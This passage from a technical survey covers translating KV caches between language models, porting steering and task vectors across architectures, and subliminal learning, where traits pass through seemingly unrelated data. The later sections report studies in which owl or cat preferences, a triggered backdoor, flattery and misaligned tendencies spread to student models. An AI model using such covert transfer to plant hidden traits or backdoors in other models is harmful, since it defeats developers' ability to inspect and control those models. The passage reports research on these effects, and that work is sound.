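
They measured memory savings and did not compare their method with text messages. In a discussion between ten agents, their method needed 0.24 GiB of cache per thousand generated tokens, compared with 0.63 to 0.69 GiB for the other methods. But only their method deleted most agents' caches after each turn, so the saving doesn't come from better translation alone. Its accuracy was 70%, compared with 65% for the best alternative, a difference of one question out of 20.

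### When each model has read something different

In the C2C experiments, the target can already see everything the source has read. Passing on a document that the target hasn't seen is a harder task and probably a more useful one. XKV, introduced by Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Dual-Cache Latent Space Communication between Heterogeneous Language Models*, is designed for this. Both models read the question, but each also reads a different part of the evidence, and neither part is enough to answer it. The translator then works in three steps:

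1. For every layer and head, it condenses each model's cache into one to three weighted averages of the keys and values, with weights that depend on trained queries.
2. A linear map converts the source's layers to the target's number of layers. A small network then merges the averages from both models into one memory vector per target layer.
3. Each position in the target's cache attends to these memory vectors and receives its own correction.

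Since the averages aren't tied to particular tokens, the method doesn't need to match tokens, so the two models can use different tokenizers and different texts.

Liu and colleagues tested all nine ordered pairings of a Qwen, a Gemma and a Llama model, including each model with itself, on five question-answering datasets. XKV averaged 52.4, compared with 48.9 for text messages and 49.8 for LCF-X, an earlier cache method that condenses only the source's cache. Its advantage over text ranged from zero when Qwen sent to Gemma to 6.4 points when Qwen sent to Llama, and text scored higher on one dataset. XKV was also 6.8 times as fast as text.

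Part of this advantage may come from training. The translator is trained on the correct answers to divided-evidence questions, so it can also adapt the target to the task and the expected form of answer, while text exchange has no trained parts. When a Qwen model passed information to another copy of itself, which required no conversion between coordinates, XKV led text by 5.7 points, more than its average lead.

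### Mixing caches without a trained translator

CacheFuse, described by Khare (2026), in *Think Before You Speak*, has no adapter to train. Both models read the same prompt, and the target answers from a weighted average of the two caches:

$$C = \theta\, C^{\text{source}} + (1 - \theta)\, C^{\text{target}}.$$

This requires caches with the same dimensions. Qwen3-8B and Qwen3-4B both have 36 layers with eight key-value heads of 128 numbers each, so each model stores 36 × 8 × 128 × 2 = 73,728 numbers per token, counting both keys and values. The smaller Qwen3-1.7B and Qwen3-0.6B also match each other, with 28 layers each. The models in each pair share a tokenizer, so they split text into the same tokens. The table gives accuracy in percent, averaged over four multiple-choice benchmarks.

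| Source → target | Target alone | Source alone | Text message | Best mixture | Source's cache only |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8B → 4B | 69.0 | 73.6 | 72.5 | 74.6 | 61.4 |
| 4B → 8B | 73.6 | 69.0 | 75.6 | 74.3 | 35.5 |
| 1.7B → 0.6B | 42.1 | 56.5 | 44.5 | 46.1 | 21.2 |
| 0.6B → 1.7B | 56.5 | 42.1 | 52.6 | 57.0 | 21.3 |

The best mixture uses whichever θ scored highest on each benchmark, which could exaggerate the gain. For 8B into 4B, any exaggeration is small, because an equal mixture on every benchmark averages 74.5%.

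Mixing the caches probably works somewhat like averaging two models' judgments, with larger gains when the source is the stronger model. The gains can't come from trained parts, because there are none, or from new evidence, because both models read the same question.

The 4B model averages 61.4% using only the 8B model's cache, which is surprising because separately trained models normally have unrelated coordinates. The result would be easier to explain if the two models belonged to one lineage. Between the two smallest models, using only the source's cache reduced accuracy to about chance.

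When passing state from the 8B model to the 4B model, CacheFuse produced the first token of an answer in 0.12 seconds, compared with 1.47 seconds for text on the same benchmark. The paper's headline 12-fold speed-up comes from this comparison. Producing the whole answer took 2.56 seconds instead of 3.92, about a third less.

### How many translators, and how much paired text?

Like the direct maps between latent spaces, the pairwise design needs N(N − 1) translators for N models, while a shared space needs 2N adapters. Both designs need six for three models, but adding an eleventh model to a group of ten requires 20 more pairwise translators or two more adapters. In Dery and colleagues' experiments, though, each adapter was generally about a quarter of the size of its model.

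Fu and colleagues also tried a shared-space version of C2C with two sources and two targets, though each source-target pair still had its own gates. With Qwen3-4B Base as the source, this version raised Qwen3-0.6B's score on one benchmark from 34.8% to 51.2%.

| Method | Maps for N models | Training text | Does the target also see the source's text? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shared space | 2N | At least 12.8 million sequences | No |
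| C2C | N(N − 1) | 500,000 instructions with responses | Yes |
| Mixture of translators | N(N − 1) | 8,000 short passages | Yes |
| XKV | N(N − 1) | Questions with divided evidence and correct answers | Only the question |
| Chen and colleagues | N(N − 1) | 32,000 training steps on instructions and questions | In some tests |
| CacheFuse | None | None | Yes |

None of these methods learns a translator from unpaired data. Training always pairs a source cache with the target's cache for the same text, with the text's continuation, or with the answer to a question about it. Anyone who can run both models can usually produce such data easily by giving them the same ordinary text. Someone with only stolen caches, and no access to the source model or the original texts, could not produce it. CacheFuse needs no training text, but it avoids the translation problem and requires both models to read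 every prompt.

### Content or added capacity?

One can test whether a target uses the source's content by giving the trained translator the source's cache for an unrelated text. Any gain that remains must come from the trained parts. The wrong cache might also lower the target's performance, so it would help to train a second translator on mismatched caches from the start. The C2C control, in which a model acts as its own source, instead tests whether a second model adds anything.

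Another approach, used by Chen and colleagues, is to hide the text from the target. The source read a question along with any answer options, and the target received only the translated cache and a prompt to begin answering. The target can't reliably do better than chance unless the cache conveys the question.

They trained their translators in two stages, first to reproduce the target's own cache and then to generate good answers. Across six ordered pairs of Qwen3 models and six benchmarks, the translated caches outperformed both text messages and C2C in 33 of 36 cases, though C2C was not designed for a target that isn't given the question. This is the clearest evidence here that content can be passed between models. Translation from a Mistral model into a Qwen model also outperformed text on the three benchmarks used in training.

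A target model that can see the question may need very little of the source's cache to score well. Chen and colleagues passed Qwen3-4B's cache to another copy of the same model and erased some of the cache's 288 groups of keys and values, one for each head in each layer. When the target could also see the question, keeping 10 well-chosen groups gave 88.3% accuracy on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, compared with 91.7% for the full cache. When it couldn't see the question, accuracy was still low with 150 groups.

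Chen and colleagues also had two source models each read a supporting document before the question was known. The target received both translated caches, the question and some irrelevant documents of its own. In all three configurations tested, it answered better than when it received text messages instead of caches or read all the documents directly. Translation can't add facts to the documents, so the advantage over direct reading probably comes from the translator's training on this task or from the source models' processing.

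## Moving lasting traits between model lineages

A translated cache lets a model use a text it never read, but the effect ends when that text leaves the context, so transferring a lasting skill or preference requires a more durable change. A transfer can give a model content about one input, graft in a component from another model, or change the model's own weights, and these last for different lengths of time.

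Content about one input vanishes with the context. Once someone clears the cache, the receiver is exactly the model it was before.

A grafted component is a piece of one network that runs inside another, like the source layers of a stitched model, and it brings its own behaviour with it. If a developer trains a model's later layers to answer in French and attaches them to another model's early layers, the combined model will probably answer in French. Detaching them ends the effect, because the other model's layers never changed.

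A change to the receiver's weights affects how it processes every input. Every copy of the changed receiver has the change, and every model fine-tuned from it starts with the change, although further training may weaken it.

A graft can sometimes be saved in a model's weights. One example is a steering vector v, a direction added to a model's activations to push its behaviour towards some trait. Adding v to a layer's output has the same effect as replacing the layer's offset b with b + v, and saving the new offset makes the change permanent.

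### Carrying a trait through a map

A stitching map could in principle carry a trait from one model to another. It is easier here to write vectors as columns. Suppose the affine map T(x) = Wx + c sends model A's vectors at some layer to model B's. Steering A replaces x with x + v, and

$$T(x + v) = Wx + Wv + c = T(x) + Wv.$$

The offset c cancels, so the direction v in A becomes Wv in B. In the cat, dog and truck example, adding (0, 2) in model A turns the dog, (2, −1), into the cat, (2, 1). The rotation from A to B sends (0, 2) to (−2, 0), and adding this to B's dog, (1, 2), gives B's cat, (−1, 2).

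A weight update needs two maps, because a layer has an input and an output. Suppose a linear layer in A computes Mx and fine-tuning adds Δ to M, which changes the output by Δx. Let $W_{\text{in}}$ map the layer's inputs from A to B and $W_{\text{out}}$ map its outputs. B needs an update Δ′ that changes the output by $W_{\text{out}}\Delta x$ when the input is $W_{\text{in}}x$. This must hold for every x, so

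$$\Delta' W_{\text{in}} = W_{\text{out}}\Delta, \qquad \Delta' = W_{\text{out}}\,\Delta\,W_{\text{in}}^{+},$$

where $W_{\text{in}}^{+}$ is the pseudoinverse. In effect, the new update converts B's input to A's coordinates, applies A's update, and converts the result back. The solution is exact if $W_{\text{in}}$ erases nothing, and otherwise it is the best fit in the least-squares sense. If the input map also has an offset, B's layer needs a constant correction to its own offset.

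The same formula works for LoRA adapters, which store an update as the product of two thin matrices, Δ = PQ. The converted adapter is $(W_{\text{out}}P)(QW_{\text{in}}^{+})$, which is just as compact.

The derivation can fail when the map is not invertible. For example, A's steering direction becomes (0, 0) in model D, which has lost the coordinate that separates the cat from the dog. No formula can move a trait to a model that lacks the features the trait depends on. The derivation can also fail when the map only shrinks a direction. If $W_{\text{in}}$ shrinks a direction to a hundredth of its length, the pseudoinverse multiplies it by 100, along with any error.

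The layers of A and B may not correspond either. A's tenth layer may compute something that B computes over three layers, in which case no single layer of B is the right place for the update.

Nonlinearities are a further problem because a map that fits before one generally doesn't fit after it. Applying ReLU to (1, −1) and then rotating by 90 degrees gives (0, 1), but rotating first and then applying ReLU gives (1, 1). One can fit a separate map on each side of the nonlinearity, but the two models' layers then correspond only approximately. Even with perfect maps, the formula reproduces the change that A needed, but B may need a different one.

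### Probes, steering vectors and autoencoders

Chen, Merullo and colleagues (2025), in *Transferring Features Across Language Models With Model Stitching*, tested such maps between a smaller and a larger model in each of the Pythia, GPT-2 and Gemma 2 families. They fitted affine maps in both directions at once by directly matching the two models' residual streams, with a penalty that made the maps nearly undo each other.

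Replacing the larger models' early layers with those of smaller models made them perform worse. GPT-2 small has a next-token loss of 3.07 and GPT-2 medium 2.77. Connecting the small model's early layers to the medium model's later ones gave a loss of 3.08, about the same as the small model alone, whereas some of the stitched vision models outperformed both of the models they were made from.

Individual directions transferred better, though unevenly. Probes trained only on Pythia-70m also worked on Pythia-160m. Steering vectors that change the language of a response transferred between the 2-billion and 9-billion-parameter Gemma models, but worked well for some languages and poorly for others. Steering towards general formatting instructions gave weaker results.

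Chen and colleagues also converted whole sparse autoencoders by combining one map with the weights that read from the model and the other with the weights that write back. The converted autoencoders were much worse than ones trained on the larger model, with up to 42% of the variance unexplained in Gemma. In Pythia, however, using them as starting points reduced the computation needed to train a good autoencoder by 30% to 50%. Features that track sentence structure, such as the last comma in a list, transferred fairly consistently, while those that track meaning tended to transfer either well or hardly at all.

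### Porting fine-tuning updates

Fine-tuning changes a model's weights, so porting the change to another model would give that model a lasting trait. Rinaldi, Panariello and colleagues (2026), in *Transporting Task Vectors across Different Architectures without Training*, port these changes with a method called THESEUS. They run the same inputs through both base models and use Procrustes to find the best orthogonal maps for each layer's inputs and outputs. They then use the formula above to convert the task vector, which is the difference between the fine-tuned and original weights. For an orthogonal map between spaces of equal size, the pseudoinverse is the transpose, so it can't magnify errors.

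The table gives average accuracy, in percent, on eight image classification tasks. The source model is always ViT-B/16, a base-sized vision transformer, fine-tuned on the task.

| Target | Target alone | With ported update | Target fine-tuned directly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wider model, different training data | 58.8 | 69.5 | 90.4 |
| Same design, different training data | 60.3 | 75.5 | 92.3 |
| Deeper and wider model | 73.6 | 80.2 | 94.6 |

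The ported updates recovered about a third to a half of the gain from fine-tuning. For the model of the same design, adding the update without conversion gave only 60.6%, so the alignment was essential. As a control, Rinaldi and colleagues sent a random update through the maps to the wider model, and it had almost no effect. The gains varied by task. On the wider model, accuracy rose from 57% to 77% for recognizing handwritten digits but by less than one point for classifying car models.

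An alternative that computed the update using pseudoinverses of the activation matrices did worse than no transfer when few images were available. With one batch of 32 images, it lowered the wider model's average accuracy from 58.8% to 42.4%, while THESEUS raised it to 64.6%.

The deeper model's layers had no natural counterparts in the source, so Rinaldi and colleagues doubled the source's depth by inserting blocks with weights averaged from their neighbours. The source's classification accuracy fell to 8.5%, yet the update computed from it still improved the target. A rough correspondence between layers may therefore be enough for a partial transfer.

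The method also improved a language model, T5-Large, by transferring an update from the larger T5-3B. With a new linear classifier trained on 20 batches of examples, the transferred update raised average accuracy on five language-inference tasks from 57.9% to 79.9%. With 100 batches, it raised accuracy only from 81.9% to 85.8%. These experiments transferred task skills, so they don't show whether a preference or a harmful habit would transfer too.

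Son, Jung and colleagues (2026), in *Bilinear Coordinate Alignment for Training-Free Task-Vector Transfer*, attribute the remaining gap to aligning only activations or only gradients. Each gradient step changes a linear layer by a multiple of $gx^\top$, where $x$ is the input and $g$ is the gradient at the output, so the total update is a sum of such products. If the two models' outputs are related by $y' = W_{\text{out}}y$, with $W_{\text{out}}$ invertible, then their gradients are related by $g' = (W_{\text{out}}^{-1})^\top g$. These two rules agree when $W_{\text{out}}$ is a rotation but not when it stretches the space. They therefore align both activations and gradients.

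*Cross-LoRA* (2025) drops the need for data altogether, and reports moving adapters between Qwen, LLaMA and Gemma models without any further training.

### Traits that pass through unrelated data

A trait can spread between models of the same lineage without any map between their latent spaces. In 2025, Alex Cloud and colleagues described subliminal learning, in which one model picks up another's trait by training on data that seems unrelated to the trait. For example, a teacher model with the instruction "You love owls" continues lists of random numbers, and a filter discards outputs that contain anything else. A student that starts from the same base model, but without the instruction, trains on the remaining outputs and often comes to name owls as its favourite animal. According to *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* (Tang, Anand and Paulo, 2026), the original experiments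 found no such transfer between independently initialized models.

*Why Ghost Outputs Teach* (Li, Ying and colleagues, 2026) repeated the experiment with cats on Qwen2.5-7B. The student named cats in 91.1% of its answers, up from 3.1% before training. A control student, trained on numbers from a teacher without the instruction, named cats in only 2.9%, so the training procedure itself did not create the preference.

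More complex traits can also transfer. *Beyond Owls* (2026) reports the transfer of a letter-counting skill and a backdoor (a hidden behaviour that appears only in response to a trigger). It also found that the effect was sensitive to experimental details.

In *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning*, Feng, Springer and colleagues (2026) trained student models on 25,800 number sequences from a teacher model that preferred cats. When all of a student's weights were updated, it named cats 3% of the time, compared with 87% when training was restricted to the smallest possible LoRA adapter. With 500,000 sequences, updating all the weights also transferred the preference strongly. A failed transfer may therefore reflect the training settings or a lack of data, even when teacher and student share a base model.

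### Why a shared starting point helps

Cloud and colleagues explained the effect with a theorem about a single small training step. Let θ be both models' starting weights, and let L be a loss that is low when a model has the trait. The teacher takes one gradient step on L, from θ to θ + δ, where $\delta = -\eta\nabla L(\theta)$ and η is a small positive number.

The student then learns to match the teacher's output on some unrelated input. Let J be the matrix that converts a small change in the weights into the resulting change in that output. The teacher's output differs from the student's by about Jδ. A gradient step on the squared difference moves the student's weights by $s = \epsilon J^\top J\delta$, where ε is again small and positive. To first order, the student's trait loss changes by

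$$\nabla L(\theta)^\top s = -\frac{1}{\eta}\,\delta^\top s = -\frac{\epsilon}{\eta}\,\|J\delta\|^2 \le 0.$$

The step therefore can't move the student away from the trait, whatever the input. If the teacher's change has any visible effect on the output, Jδ is not zero and the student moves towards the trait.

A student with different starting weights has a different matrix, J′, and the gap r between its output and the teacher's also includes every other difference between the two models. The student's step, $\epsilon J'^\top r$, is therefore not guaranteed to point towards the trait.

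Cloud and colleagues isolated the effect in a smaller experiment. The teacher is a small network that learns to recognize handwritten digits and also has a few extra outputs that play no part in its training. The student learns only to match those extra outputs on images of random noise. In Li and colleagues' version, a student with the teacher's starting weights then recognized 75.2% of real digits, although it had never trained on one. A student with different starting weights recognized 9.5%, about the same as guessing.

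The theorem covers only one step, but training takes many. Kitkana and Arora (2026), in *Sustained Gradient Alignment Mediates Subliminal Learning in a Multi-Step Setting*, measured the angle between the student's updates and the direction that would improve digit recognition. The two were almost perpendicular, with an average cosine similarity of 0.0075, but the similarity was positive on 78% of steps. Removing this small shared component from each update reduced final accuracy from 55% to 10%, while the student matched the extra outputs just as well. The student had therefore acquired the trait through small updates in the same direction that added up over many steps.

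Transfer can be weak even when the teacher and student start from the same weights. In *Quantum Subliminal Learning*, Zhang and Chen (2026) found that transfer rose and then fell as the teacher moved farther from the shared starting point, and the theorem's approximation is less accurate at larger distances. They also trained teachers to confuse trousers with sandals in pictures of clothing, then trained students with the same starting weights to copy only the teachers' outputs on digits. Convolutional students acquired almost none of the confusion, apparently because it barely affected the teachers' digit outputs.

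The starting weights need to match only up to symmetries such as reordering the units. If we reorder a student's units along with their weights, gradient descent makes the same changes in the new order, and the outputs change in the same way. So a difference in coordinates alone doesn't block the trait. But separately trained models also differ in how their weights link one behaviour, such as choosing numbers, to another, such as naming animals.

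Blank, Bhatia and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation*, describe this link in terms of steering. In the models they tested, the instruction to love an animal acts much like adding one vector to the teacher's activations. When they removed that vector while the teacher wrote its numbers, the student acquired almost none of the preference. Training on unaltered numbers gave the student a closely aligned vector, and undoing that change removed more than half of the trait.

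The same vector affects how a model handles both animals and numbers, but its effect on numbers is specific to the model. Steering a model with its own trait vector helped it predict numbers written by a copy of itself with the same trait, but steering OLMo made it worse at predicting Qwen's numbers.

### Later results across model families

Tang and colleagues have shown that teacher and student need not start from the same weights. As recently as August 2026, *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation* (2026) had argued that they must. Tang and colleagues trained many teachers and students from two families of small language models, Pythia and OLMo, varying what each pair had in common. The table shows how often a student's preference for the teacher's animal exceeded that of every control student, and the median and largest rise, in percentage points, in those students' probability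 of naming that animal.

| Teacher and student | Students above every control | Median rise | Largest rise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same Pythia model | 97% | 35.3 | 98.9 |
| Same starting weights, different data order | 47% | 6.0 | 85.7 |
| Different starting weights, same data order | 16% | 1.9 | 29.2 |
| Different starting weights and data order | 19% | 0.8 | 61.1 |
| One Pythia and one OLMo model | 14% | 2.5 | 18.9 |

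Every row has far more successes than chance would produce, so transfer requires neither shared weights nor a shared design, but it is usually much weaker without them. The strongest results across Pythia models often came after long training that also damaged the student's general language ability.

Feng and colleagues found a similar gap between larger models. They trained a Qwen student and a Llama student on the same million number sequences from a Qwen teacher with a preference for cats. The Qwen student named cats in 57% to 80% of its answers, and the Llama student did so in a few percent, up from none in 1,000 answers before training.

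Part of the signal is just how often each number appears, which is simpler than the theorem might suggest. Tang and colleagues replaced the teacher's numbers with random ones drawn with the same frequencies, which removed any pattern in their order. Students of the same model as the teacher still acquired 40% to 92% of the usual preference in Pythia, but only 5% to 36% in OLMo. A model from another family might pick up such frequencies more easily than subtle patterns, but this experiment didn't test that.

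Tang and colleagues also trained students on the teacher's full list of next-token probabilities instead of its written output. A preference for bears passed from teacher to student in 26 of 30 pairs of different models. This transfer is less surprising because the probabilities include those of animal names even when the text mentions no animals. In a related test that used only the teacher's most likely tokens, removing animal names eliminated almost all transfer from Pythia-160M to Pythia-410M.

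Traits pass between model families more readily through ordinary text than through numbers, partly because filters miss some hints of the trait in the text. In one dataset meant to convey a hidden fondness for Catholicism, Feng and colleagues found that about one answer in 200 contained a word such as "grace" or "reverence". Text that the teacher didn't write can also transmit a trait. *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (2026) reports that selected examples from an existing dataset gave several models a tendency towards flattery or misaligned behaviour.

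### Why translation does not remove the barrier

Even if the latent spaces of Qwen and Llama are translatable, a preference may not pass between them as easily as between two copies of Qwen. A student model trained to imitate number sequences receives only the numbers and adjusts its own weights to predict them. It never uses a translation between the latent spaces, so one could exist without affecting the training.

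Suppose a good map W converts Qwen's cat direction v to Llama's space. Steering Llama with Wv may well make it favour cats, but Llama wouldn't necessarily write the same numbers as a steered Qwen. It would if the two models matched exactly under the map and their later layers responded identically. Real maps capture the main structure of the latent space but miss many details, and the link between cats and numbers may be one of them.

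Two models of one lineage share such links because they inherited them. Similarly, the BERT-based text encoders had vectors that were comparable without translation because the encoders shared an ancestor. Someone who wants to move a trait between lineages by translation has to run the same inputs through both models, fit maps for the relevant layers, convert the update and write it into the target's weights. This requires access to the internals of both models, whereas subliminal learning requires only that a developer train one model on another's output.

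Choosing a teacher from another lineage should therefore reduce accidental transfer, but doesn't rule it out. In *Scaling Model-Generated Distillation Data Can Make Latent Teacher Traits More Recoverable* (2026), a Qwen teacher had instructions to identify as GPT. A Gemma student trained on 100,000 of the teacher's outputs, with all identity names removed, ranked GPT first among its possible identities.
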